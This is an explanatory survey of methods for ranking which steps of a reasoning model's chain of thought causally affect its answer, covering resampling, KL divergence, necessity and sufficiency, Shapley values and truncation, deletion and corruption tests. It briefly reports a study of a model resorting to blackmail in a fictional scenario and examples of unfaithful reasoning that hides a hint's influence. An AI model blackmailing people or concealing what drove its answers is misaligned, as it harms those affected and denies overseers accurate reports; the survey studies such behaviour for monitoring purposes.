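# Finding the causally pivotal tokens in a reasoning model's chain of thought, and how far importance rankings can be trusted

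## What it means for part of a chain of thought to matter

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. The chain often runs to thousands of words. Some sentences determine the answer, while others could be removed without changing it. An importance ranking orders the parts by how much they affect the answer. Safety researchers read chains of thought for signs of misbehavior, and they want these rankings to learn which sentences the behavior depends on. Engineers want them because long chains are expensive to generate, and removing the parts that don't affect the answer would reduce that expense.

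Researchers rank the parts of a chain of thought by importance in several ways. They delete or corrupt a piece of text and check whether the answer changes, or they have the model rewrite everything after a chosen point many times. They also alter values inside the model while it processes its own reasoning, and they train separate programs to predict which parts matter. The resulting rankings often conflict, partly because of measurement noise and partly because "important" can refer to several different quantities. A step can score near zero on one of them and near the top on another.

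### Sampling text one token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, short pieces of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

p(next token | all tokens so far) = Softmax(W h)

Here h is the model's hidden state at the latest position, a long list of numbers computed from the text up to that point, and W is a matrix that converts it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate tokens give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature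 makes the probabilities more or less uneven. At a temperature of 0.6, the same scores give 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe what follows as a loop. Call the user's input S(0). In each cycle k the model M processes the whole sequence S(k) and produces one token, which joins the end of the sequence:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Only the tokens carry information from one cycle to the next. (Real systems also store intermediate values to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens.) Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word between resets. Anything the person will need later has to be on the board. Each token is therefore part of the input to every later computation, so changing any token can in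 principle affect the final answer.

A single token can sometimes change a model's final answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked who the current British head of state is. The model answers Queen Elizabeth if it samples "2021" when stating the current year, and King Charles if it samples "2024."

Because a model samples each token at random, the same prompt can lead to different chains of thought and different answers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain is therefore a poor basis for causal claims, and that researchers should study the distribution of chains a prompt can produce. Nobody can write out the full distribution, but it is easy to sample from. A researcher picks a point in a chain and keeps everything before it, including the prompt, as a prefix. The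 model then continues from that prefix to a final answer, and each such continuation is called a rollout. Resampling means collecting many rollouts from the same prefix and counting how often each answer appears.

The counts are only estimates. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) found that their error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, as ordinary sampling noise does, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. At a true probability of 0.5, 100 rollouts give a standard error of 0.05. Small effects take many more rollouts to detect. For example, separating a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.94 by two standard errors takes roughly 4,200 rollouts from each prefix.

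### Measuring a change in the answers

Once a researcher has the answer distribution with a step and without it, the two need comparing. If only one answer is of interest, subtraction will do. If several are, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers x. Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y. Without a certain sentence, rollouts split evenly between them. With the sentence, 90% end in X and 10% in Y. Taking the distribution without the sentence as P, the divergence is

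0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, and swapping P and Q in the same example gives 0.37. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) puts the distribution without the sentence first, and anyone comparing numbers with that paper's has to use the same order.

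Three properties of KL divergence affect importance rankings. It has no sign, so a sentence that lowers X from 0.5 to 0.1 also scores 0.51. It gives more weight to changes near certainty, so a ten-point rise scores about 0.02 from 0.50 to 0.60 but about 0.17 from 0.89 to 0.99. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, add that probability moving among irrelevant answers can inflate it. For example, if the correct answer stays at 0.5 while one wrong answer falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and another rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the divergence is 0.42, although the chance of a correct answer has not changed. When an outcome has only two values, a signed difference avoids these problems, and Macar and colleagues used one to study yes-or-no hiring decisions.

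### Importance, faithfulness and legibility

A step is causally important if changing it changes the distribution of answers. This is narrower than faithfulness, which is how well the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. It is also separate from legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the text.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example that distinguishes legibility, causal importance and faithfulness. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It computes the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. If the prompt also includes a false line stating that the three lengths sum to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step and give 32 as its answer, without mentioning the hint. That step is legible, and it may well be causally important, since the answer repeats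 its number. But it is unfaithful, because it presents a number that came from the hint as the result of an addition.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation. Its steps should be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would change the conclusion. The conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning rather than on an unstated motive. The explanation should be complete, meaning that it discloses every critical cause, though it need not report every internal computation. Finally, the reasoning should be sound, a condition they apply loosely because a model can itself reason badly. Measuring causal importance provides evidence about the first two conditions. It cannot establish completeness, because editing the written steps cannot reveal a cause that never appears in them.

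Text can also matter a great deal without explaining anything. Levy and colleagues consider a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but that list doesn't explain how it got to 42. A second program could store every value with ten added, writing 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. Each entry would be just as necessary, but a reader who took the entries at face value would be wrong about all of them.

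Ordinary measures of legibility do not test for importance. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0 to 4 by whether the user could follow the reasoning without outside help. By their definition, a chain can earn full marks even if it is confused or uninformative about the final output. They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report evidence on legibility but define the term differently. Someone judging an importance ranking needs to know, more specifically, whether a reader can tell from the text which steps changed the answer, and even clearly written text may not show this.

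### Choosing the unit and the outcome

Anyone who ranks parts of a chain must first decide what counts as a part. Tokens are the finest unit and the one the model samples. Most studies use larger steps but define them differently. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because they considered them more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. Their chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. Du and colleagues split at blank lines instead, which produces paragraph-like steps.

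Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* that intervening on a single token or step often has too little effect to measure, so they remove many steps at once. They treat importance as continuous, but for their experiments they label only the most and least important steps, so their "important" and "removable" steps don't make up the whole chain.

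A ranking also depends on the choice of outcome, the event whose probability the steps raise or lower. The two usual choices are that the model gives the correct answer and that it gives the same answer as in the original chain. These are the same event if the original chain ended correctly, but they differ if it ended in error. Suppose the model almost never solves a problem, and one sentence in the original chain commits it to one wrong answer instead of another. The sentence leaves the chance of a correct answer at 0.05 but raises the chance of the original answer from 0.20 to 0.90, so it matters only under the second choice of outcome.

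Such cases are common enough to change how many steps count as consequential. Du and colleagues applied one procedure to the same set of responses and found 7,563 consequential steps when the outcome was the model's own answer and 3,600 when it was the correct answer. Correctness is a suitable outcome for work on improving a model's accuracy. The model's own answer is the right one for studies of faithfulness, which examine what caused the model's behavior. The outcome can also be a behavior rather than an answer. Macar and colleagues studied whether a model resorts to blackmail in a fictional scenario, using a second language model to classify each response.

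### Necessity, sufficiency and advantage

With the unit and outcome settled, there remains the definition of importance itself. Necessity is how much the answer changes when a part is missing and the rest remains. Sufficiency is how far a part supports the answer when the rest is missing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, write the two as a matched pair. Let s be the step under test, C the steps before it and y* the answer that the model gives after its full chain. A prime marks a version with small random errors in its numbers:

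Necessity = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)

Sufficiency = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

The necessity and sufficiency tests both corrupt the step and record the drop in probability. They differ in the state of the earlier reasoning, which is intact in the necessity test and already damaged in the sufficiency test.

Tests of necessity differ in what the model does after the change and in what text replaces the original. In a forced answer, the researcher cuts the reasoning off and makes the model answer at once, so it cannot repair the gap. If the model is free to continue, it may write the missing step again. A replacement is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point and off-policy otherwise, as with most sentences that a researcher writes by hand. The counterfactual importance of Bogdan and colleagues measures necessity using on-policy replacements. It is the KL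 divergence between the distributions of answers that follow the original sentence and those that follow resampled sentences with a different meaning.

Sufficiency alone is too weak a test. The sentence "The answer is 7" is sufficient for the answer 7 on any problem, because the model can copy it. Nikankin and colleagues therefore remove steps that reveal the answer on their own. They also require a shortened chain to be attainable, meaning that the model assigns it a reasonably high probability given the prompt.

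Advantage comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Du and colleagues apply it to reasoning steps. Let s be the prefix, a the next step, and let the reward be 1 if the chosen outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The value V(s) is the probability of the outcome when the model continues freely from s. Q(s, a) is the probability of the outcome when the model continues after writing a. The advantage of the step is the difference:

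A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A step's advantage is how much more probable the final answer is after that step than after what the model would typically have written there. In one chain they measured by resampling, a self-check that uncovered a sign error raised the probability of the final answer from about 0.52 to about 0.94, an advantage of 0.42. They call a step consequential when its advantage exceeds 0.1 in either direction. Other researchers call steps or tokens pivotal, also relative to a stated threshold.

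The probability after one step is also the probability before the next, so the advantages along a chain add up to the final probability minus the starting one. If the model would give its eventual answer 95% of the time from the prompt alone, all its steps together can contribute a net 0.05 at most. Merging neighboring steps also adds their advantages, so if a step with an advantage of +0.3 is followed by one with −0.3, a paragraph containing both has an advantage of zero.

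A step can have zero advantage and still be logically necessary. Du and colleagues illustrate this with the evaluation of a Boolean expression, a formula built from true and false. For (True or False) and (not False), the model writes that "True or False" is True, then that "not False" is True, and concludes that the whole expression is True. If the model is strong enough to reach the correct answer from every prefix, V is 1 before the first step and Q is 1 after it, so that step has zero advantage, as does every other step. But the first step is still necessary, because if the model had written that "True or False" is False and reasoned correctly from there, it would have answered False.

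A variation with made-up numbers shows where the disagreement comes from. Let the model get the first subexpression right 99 times in 100, slip once, and never recover from a slip. Before the step, V is 0.99. After the correct step, Q is 1.00, for an advantage of 0.01. The value V already includes the correct step, weighted by how often the model writes it, so the step is competing mostly against itself. Du and colleagues prove that comparing a step only with its alternatives gives

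A(s, a) / (1 − π)

where π is the probability that the model writes that step next. Here the result is 0.01/0.01, or 1.00, the largest possible effect. It follows that a step the model writes 99% of the time can never have an advantage above 0.01, however much the answer relies on its content. They did not test the alternative measure in practice, because it requires deciding when two differently worded steps count as different. If the model never slips at all, there are no alternatives to compare with and the formula becomes 0/0.

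Du and colleagues regard the zero in the Boolean case as correct, since an observer learns nothing new from the step about how the run will end. That is reasonable if the aim is to find when a run's outcome was decided. But it would be a serious mistake to delete steps because they have zero advantage. Every step in the Boolean chain has zero advantage, and cutting them all would remove the entire written computation.

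### Steps that work jointly and steps that back each other up

Testing for necessity can also miss steps that matter when a chain reaches its answer by more than one route. For example, a chain might contain two steps, A and B, either of which is enough to settle the answer. B might be a second derivation that confirms the first. With illustrative numbers, the probability of a correct forced answer is 0.95 with both steps present, 0.94 with only B, 0.93 with only A, and 0.20 with neither.

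Deleting A alone lowers accuracy by 0.01, and deleting B alone lowers it by 0.02. By this test neither step matters, and a ranking based on single deletions would put both at the bottom. An engineer who trimmed the chain starting with the lowest-ranked steps would then remove both, and accuracy would fall from 0.95 to 0.20.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, handles this case better. It averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.93, a gain of 0.73. If B is already there, adding A raises the probability from 0.94 to 0.95, a gain of 0.01, so A's average is 0.37. B's gains are 0.74 and 0.02, which average 0.38. The two shares add up to 0.75, the difference between the probability with both steps and with neither.

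Zhao, Sun and colleagues call steps that back each other up in this way an "or" case. They contrast it with an "and" case, in which the answer fails if any one of the steps is missing. In an "and" case, for example, the probability might be 0.95 with both steps, 0.25 with only A, 0.22 with only B, and again 0.20 with neither.

| Measure | "Or" pair, step A | "Or" pair, step B | "And" pair, step A | "And" pair, step B |
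|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when deleted from the full chain | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gain when added on its own | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gain in written order, A then B | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Shapley share | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Deleting a step detects "and" steps but misses "or" steps, while adding a step on its own does the opposite. Forcing an answer after each step, which yields the gains in written order, credits whichever "or" step the model wrote first and whichever "and" step it wrote last. The Shapley shares are sensible for both kinds of pair but nearly the same, so an engineer can't use them to decide whether a step is safe to cut. Identifying the kind of pair requires comparing the deletion and addition figures. This is the reasoning behind the True-Thinking Score of Zhao, Sun and colleagues, which averages the sizes of the necessity and sufficiency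 effects.

Advantage gives yet another result for the "or" pair. If the model would almost always go on to write A or B, its chance of a correct answer is already about 0.94 before it writes A, so A's advantage is close to zero.

Deleting one part at a time can also understate importance in other uses of the same mathematics. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team of AI agents in which every member has an identical clone, so removing any one agent appears to do no harm because its clone can do the same work. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that when several solution attempts follow the same reasoning path, Shapley values split their shared worth equally, whereas leaving out one attempt at a time can understate it.

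However, Shapley values are hard to compute for a real chain. An exact calculation evaluates every subset of the parts, and *SalaMAnder* (2025), which applies the method to chains of thought, notes that the computation required doubles with each part added. A chain of 144 sentences has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. *SalaMAnder* samples a small fraction of them and groups tokens into mathematical expressions to reduce their number. Even with sampling, most subsets are disjointed texts that the model would never have written, and its answers after reading them may be poor evidence of its normal behavior.

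Necessity and sufficiency also differ in real chains. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, measured both for individual tokens in 100 chains on math problems, using a small Qwen model. For necessity, they erased a token's internal values from the full chain. For sufficiency, they inserted those values into a run with no chain. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The overlap between the top 30% of tokens in each ranking was 0.28, about what two unrelated rankings would produce. Each ranking was informative when tested by its own measure, so noise is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement.

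This complicates the common finding that most steps are individually dispensable. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) removed steps one at a time from the chains of four models and found that at most 8.9% were critical in any setting. The paper notes that this is a stricter test than truncation, which tests only whether some prefix is enough. But the figure can't distinguish steps that do nothing from steps that have a backup.

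*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that a model with several genuine routes to an answer would look as if its reasoning were decorative. It tries to rule out such backups by arguing that a model with k independent routes should show a necessity of about 1/k. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% when classifying the sentiment of short texts, which would imply an absurd 1,000 or more routes to a two-way choice. The 1/k rule holds if the model relies on one route at a time and cannot switch to another when that one is removed. It does not hold when the routes are full backups for each other. In the "or" pair above, two routes are enough to push necessity down to 0.01 or 0.02, for which the rule would give 50 to 100 routes. The conclusion about GPT-5.4 may still be right, since a strong model hardly needs written reasoning to judge whether a sentence is positive. Showing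 this would require removing several steps together, or damaging the surrounding reasoning before testing the step.

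## Deleting, truncating and corrupting reasoning text

The most direct way to test whether a piece of reasoning matters is to edit the text and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can cut the chain off and force an answer, delete one step, replace one step with a faulty version, or delete tokens one at a time and re-measure after each deletion. These methods require very different amounts of compute. The table gives rough figures for a chain of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, the average in the study by Bogdan and colleagues.

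| Edit | Work for one chain |
|---|---|
| Cut after each sentence | 144 forced answers |
| Delete each sentence in turn | 144 forced answers, each after re-reading the text past the gap |
| Corrupt each sentence in turn | The same, plus writing 144 faulty sentences |
| Delete 30% of tokens, one at a time | About 4.5 million evaluations of the text |

Truncating takes the least compute because every shortened chain is the beginning of the same text, so the model can reuse stored intermediate values.

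### Cutting the chain short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the truncation and corruption tests that most later work adapts. In the truncation test, which they called early answering, they cut the chain short and had the model answer. In the corruption test, they had a language model add a mistake to one of the steps. They treated an unchanged answer as a possible sign that the model was not relying on its written reasoning.

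The results varied widely between tasks. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied most on their reasoning in AQuA and LogiQA, two sets of questions on algebra and logic, perhaps because they could not do those tasks without it. Larger models relied less on their reasoning in most tasks. These results predate today's reasoning models, which write far longer chains, so they are a poor guide to current systems. Researchers still use the tests, with changes.

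For reasoning models, the largest truncation measurement is in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, where Zhai and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). They sampled 2,520 chains and kept the 1,880 that ended in a correct answer. They then cut each chain after its first step, after its second, and so on, and forced an answer each time. (In chains of more than 30 steps, they tested 30 evenly spaced points.) If N is the number of steps in the chain and k* is the length of the shortest prefix that gives the correct answer, then

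redundancy = 1 − k*/N

In one problem, the domain of log x² is x < a or x > b, and the task is to find a + b. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps. The first step established that x can be anything except 0, so a and b are both 0. The redundancy is therefore 1 − 1/86, or 99%. On a problem about converting between number bases, the same model wrote 45 steps, and all of them were necessary.

Zhai and colleagues ran the test twice. In the main version, the model that wrote the chain also gave the forced answers. In the second, an external judge, GPT-4o mini, answered from the same prefixes. The table shows the average redundancy in percent.

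| Model | GSM8K, own answers | GSM8K, external judge | MATH-500, own answers | MATH-500, external judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8 | 58.1 | 69.0 | 58.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5 | 59.7 | 91.0 | 60.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5 | 34.1 | 61.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6 | 33.5 | 90.9 | 31.0 |

Between 61% and 93% of the steps could be cut from the end of the chain without changing the model's answer. In six of the eight settings, the first step alone was enough for the median chain.

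These figures need a no-reasoning baseline, which the definition leaves out. The shortest prefix it allows is one step, so it can't distinguish a first step that solved the problem from a problem the model could have answered without reasoning. In the second case, a 23-step chain would still score 96%, the maximum for that length. QwQ-32B's chains on GSM8K averaged 23 steps and scored 92.5%, close to that maximum.

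The missing baseline also makes it harder to interpret the gap between the two versions, which reaches 60 points for Qwen3. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style. But it may have solved many problems directly from the question, whatever the prefix contained, while the external judge was told to use only the reasoning it was given. The lower figures are therefore the better measure of what the text conveys to a reader. Estimating when the model could have stopped requires the higher figures and an added run with no reasoning.

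*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) includes a test similar to that run. Lanham and colleagues had also tried replacing the chain with filler dots. The 2025 test replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This provides the baseline, but it gives only one yes-or-no result for the whole chain, so it can't rank the steps.

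Redundancy fell as problems got harder. Between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH-500, it dropped from 73% to 46% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and by 10 to 13 points for the other models. This fits Lanham and colleagues' suggestion that models rely more on their reasoning when they can't do a task without it.

Even when much of a finished chain proves redundant, an engineer can't tell from that when to stop a chain that is still running. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended on the same number. This cut the word count by 68%, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often restates an intermediate result before the final calculation.

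### When a forced stop doesn't stop the reasoning

Truncation tests assume that a model stops reasoning when the researcher inserts the marker that normally ends its chain of thought. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models often keep reasoning after the marker. They studied four models on five benchmarks, using two methods that choose where to stop the reasoning early and insert the marker there. Sometimes the model continued reasoning where its answer should have been, then produced a second end marker.

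How often this happened varied widely by model. Under the two stopping methods, the average rates were 34% and 23% for QwQ-32B, and 16% and 28% for R1-Distill-14B. For Qwen3-14B and R1-Distill-1.5B, the average was below 3%. With R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, it never happened when the model ended its reasoning naturally, but it happened about 40% of the time when the early stop removed 90% to 100% of the reasoning. The error is therefore worst for the shortest prefixes, which produce the highest redundancy scores.

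As far as Koh and colleagues could tell, the extra text was real reasoning. It tended to be longer when the early stop had cut more (correlation 0.67), and it contained most of the uses of "Wait", a word these models often write when they reconsider.

Reasoning past the inserted marker also seems to have helped the model. Koh and colleagues increased the model's attention to the marker, which made it much more likely to stop reasoning. On the problems where R1-Distill-14B had kept reasoning, accuracy then fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on MATH-500 (99 problems) and from 84.1% to 68.2% on GSM8K (44 problems). Accuracy rose slightly on the remaining problems in both benchmarks, so general damage from the intervention probably doesn't explain the drops. A researcher who inserted only the marker would have credited the short prefix with answers that depended on further reasoning.

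The redundancy figures from Zhai and colleagues also include QwQ-32B, but this problem is less likely to affect them. After the end marker, their prompt continues with "The final answer is" and opens the box in which the model writes its answer. They also limit the output to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for more reasoning. Anyone running a truncation test should take similar precautions and check the forced answers for a second end marker.

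### Deleting one step

Zhai and colleagues isolated single steps with the deletion test described earlier and found that at most 8.9% were critical in any setting. Across both benchmarks, only 205 of their 11,549 deletions changed the judge's answer from right to wrong.

Another of their experiments suggests why so few deletions mattered. They gave the judge only the last part of each chain. For QwQ-32B, the judge recovered the correct answer every time, even from the last 5% of the text. When given the beginning instead, it needed about half of the chain to reach 75% to 85% accuracy. By the end of a chain, the model has usually written down its answer, so a judge that sees the ending can copy the answer. Deleting a step from the middle then has no effect, even if the model could never have reached the ending without that step.

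Deleting a step while leaving the ending intact therefore tests whether the finished text still reveals the answer. It provides little evidence about whether the step helped produce that text. Testing that requires removing the later steps too, or having the model regenerate them. A smaller concern is that telling the reader in the prompt that one step was missing may have encouraged it to fill the gap.

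### Corrupting one step

Corrupting a step, unlike deleting it, gives the model something false to follow. If the answer changes to match the error, that is good evidence the model used the step. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues point out, a model that can continue writing after the error may detect and correct it. The answer then stays the same even though the model took the step into account.

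Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid this by corrupting a step and removing everything after it. They also replace the right-or-wrong outcome with a finer measure based on logits, the token scores that softmax converts into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token. Their measure, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), is the percentage of the margin that disappears:

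NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. A score above 100 means that a wrong token has overtaken the correct one, and a negative score means that the corruption made the correct answer more likely. To compare models, Ye and colleagues also divide both margins by a constant that reflects how widely each model's logits vary, but this constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The comparison therefore depends only on dividing by the clean margin, which makes the score unstable when that margin is small.

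The study tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logical deduction and GSM8K, with about 100 examples per task. It corrupted the reasoning text by, for example, changing an entity or a number, and kept only corruptions that barely altered the length and still read plausibly to the model. On GSM8K, the Llama and DeepSeek models had average scores above 96, so the arithmetic in the text was nearly indispensable. On logical deduction, Llama averaged 84.3 and DeepSeek 20.6. Gemma averaged −52.5 while getting 99% of the answers right.

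Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning on that task was an after-the-fact rationalization, but their design allows another explanation. The clean chain is complete, while the corrupted chain stops at the faulty step, so the score combines the effects of the error and of losing the later steps. If those later steps lowered Gemma's confidence, removing them would raise the margin regardless of the error's effect. Cutting the clean chain at the same step would separate the two effects.

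The score peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, at step 5 of 6 on GSM8K, and later steps added little. This looks very different from the one-step prefixes in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, but Ye and colleagues used older, smaller models that produce short chains and probably need to write their arithmetic down. A reasoning model can solve much of GSM8K without writing anything, and then fill many more steps with checks.

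### Deleting tokens greedily

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, rank individual tokens with a procedure they call greedy pruning. It starts from a complete chain with a correct answer and works as follows:

1. For each remaining token, compute how likely the text would be, according to the model, if that token were gone.
2. Delete the token whose removal leaves the likelihood highest.
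3. Record its place in the order of deletion, and repeat on the shortened text until the chain reaches the desired length.

Tokens that go early rank as unimportant, and tokens that survive rank as important. The result depends on which likelihood the procedure tries to preserve. With Q as the question, R as the remaining reasoning and A as the answer, the two options are

Answer-only: log P(A | Q, R)

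Joint: log P(R, A | Q)

The answer-only objective measures how well the remaining text supports the answer. The joint objective, which Singh and Hakkani-Tür use by default, also measures how probable the remaining reasoning is. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6 to the joint score, while a token with a probability of 0.99 contributes only −0.01. Deleting a token removes its contribution, so if neither token affects the rest of the text, the procedure deletes the less probable one first. A joint ranking therefore combines a token's usefulness with its predictability, and the answer-only objective is the better choice for someone who cares only about the answer.

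To see which tokens survive, they had another language model sort the tokens of 1,000 GSM8K chains into six categories. Numbers, operators and equations survived far more often than random deletion would predict. Pronouns and similar references were deleted early. Words for quantities, such as "half" and "total", were also deleted earlier than average, while grammatical words, names and phrases that narrate the reasoning were closer to the average. The answer-only objective gave the same broad order, but with smaller differences between categories. Part of the pattern under the joint objective therefore comes from preserving plausible reasoning beyond what the answer needs.

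Weaker models trained on the pruned chains did better than models trained on chains of the same length from four other pruning methods, including one that learned token importance from GPT-4's labels. The joint objective also worked better here than the answer-only one. These results show that the remaining tokens carry enough information to teach another model, but they don't show that the original model relied on those tokens.

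Token rankings also changed as the text shrank. Rankings computed on the full chain predicted later deletions worse than rankings recomputed after earlier deletions, as expected if tokens are redundant. Deleting one copy of a number, for example, makes the remaining copy more important. Recomputing protects that last copy, which a list of single deletions would not do, but it also gives two nearly interchangeable tokens very different ranks depending on which was deleted first.

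Recomputing also makes the method slow. Removing 30% of a 250-token chain takes about 16,000 evaluations. Singh and Hakkani-Tür needed about 20 hours on eight H100 processors to process 8,000 chains, and they describe the method as practical for chains of up to about 500 tokens. A small neural network may be a faster substitute. They trained one on 200 examples to predict the likelihood after each deletion from the attention a token receives from later tokens. On 1,000 new examples, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true values.

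They warn that the ranks are not meant as faithful or causal explanations of the model's internal computation. The ranks measure how sensitive the likelihood is to deletions, and the heavily pruned text is unlike anything the model would write. Their experiments also covered only correct chains from ordinary instruction-tuned models, so it is unclear how the method would behave on a reasoning model's long and often mistaken explorations.

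### Replies to redundancy

Editing tests give misleading results mainly because of redundancy, as in the earlier example with steps A and B. One response is to remove many steps at once and search for a small set that suffices. Another is to damage the surrounding text before testing a step.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues take the second approach in the sufficiency half of their True-Thinking Score:

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

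They corrupt text by raising or lowering its numbers by 1, 2 or 3. If the step under test has no numbers, they delete it. The model then has to answer immediately after the step.

They tested reasoning versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, along with Nemotron-1.5B, mostly on competition mathematics. Most steps scored near zero. For the Qwen model on AIME, a difficult high-school competition, the mean score was about 0.03, with 6.4% of steps above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Among steps in which the model appeared to check its work, about 12% for Qwen and 21% for Nemotron scored below 0.005, meaning they had almost no effect.

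The 2.3% leaves out some steps that matter. Each effect can be at most 1, so a step that is fully sufficient but not at all necessary, or the reverse, scores 0.5. Only steps with large effects of both kinds can pass 0.7, which excludes the pure backups that the score was designed to catch. The 0.3 threshold is better for identifying backups because they can pass it.

Asking for an immediate answer can also make early steps seem less important than they are. Suppose that step 10 of 100 computes a radius that all later steps depend on. If the model answers right after step 10, it will probably be wrong whether the radius is correct or not, so both effects are close to zero. The step looks decorative because the model has not yet had a chance to use it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average. This bias would produce that pattern, but later steps may also matter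 more. They describe their method as approximate and say that it may miss some causal pathways.

Some evidence suggests that including sufficiency adds information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues used high- and low-scoring steps to build a vector that, when added to the model's internal values, changes how much it relies on a step. In two tests, vectors based on the full score changed the model's answers in 38% and 62.5% of cases, compared with 10% and 41.6% for vectors based on necessity alone.

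AttriCoT, a method from IBM Research, addresses the problem of early steps by measuring the effect of each step on all the later ones. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) build a structural causal model of a single chain. This is a set of equations that describe how each part depends on the parts before it, including the sentences of the question. For a given step t, the equation is

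log P(step t) = baseline + the sum of the weights of all earlier parts that are present

The weight of an earlier part is its importance for step t. To estimate the weights, Wei and colleagues delete each part once, run the model on the remaining text, and record how the average log probability of each later step changes. They then fit the equations by linear regression. The method generates no text and needs only one pass per part, because each pass gives the effect of one deletion on every later step. In the radius example, AttriCoT could connect step 10 to the later steps that use the radius, and those steps to the answer.

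But AttriCoT does much less to account for redundancy. It deletes each part once, which gives as many measurements as unknowns, so each weight is the drop in log probability when that part is deleted (unless the researcher adds an optional penalty on large weights). Two parts that back each other up would still both get small weights. Wei and colleagues also tried a version that deletes random pairs as well, which doubles the number of deletions. For a chain with 100 parts, that covers 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so it would miss most pairs that back each other up. And because the equations only add weights together, they can't represent two parts mattering jointly. Wei and colleagues list the limited linear model and the simple deletions among the method's weaknesses.

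To evaluate the rankings, they deleted the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text before each step, and measured how far the step's log probability fell. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's rankings did 3% to 19% better than the best version of a method by Bogdan and colleagues that blocks attention to one sentence at a time. Deleting pairs added less than 1%. The evaluation favors AttriCoT somewhat because it uses the same kind of deletion and the same log probabilities as the method.

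### Deletion while an agent is working

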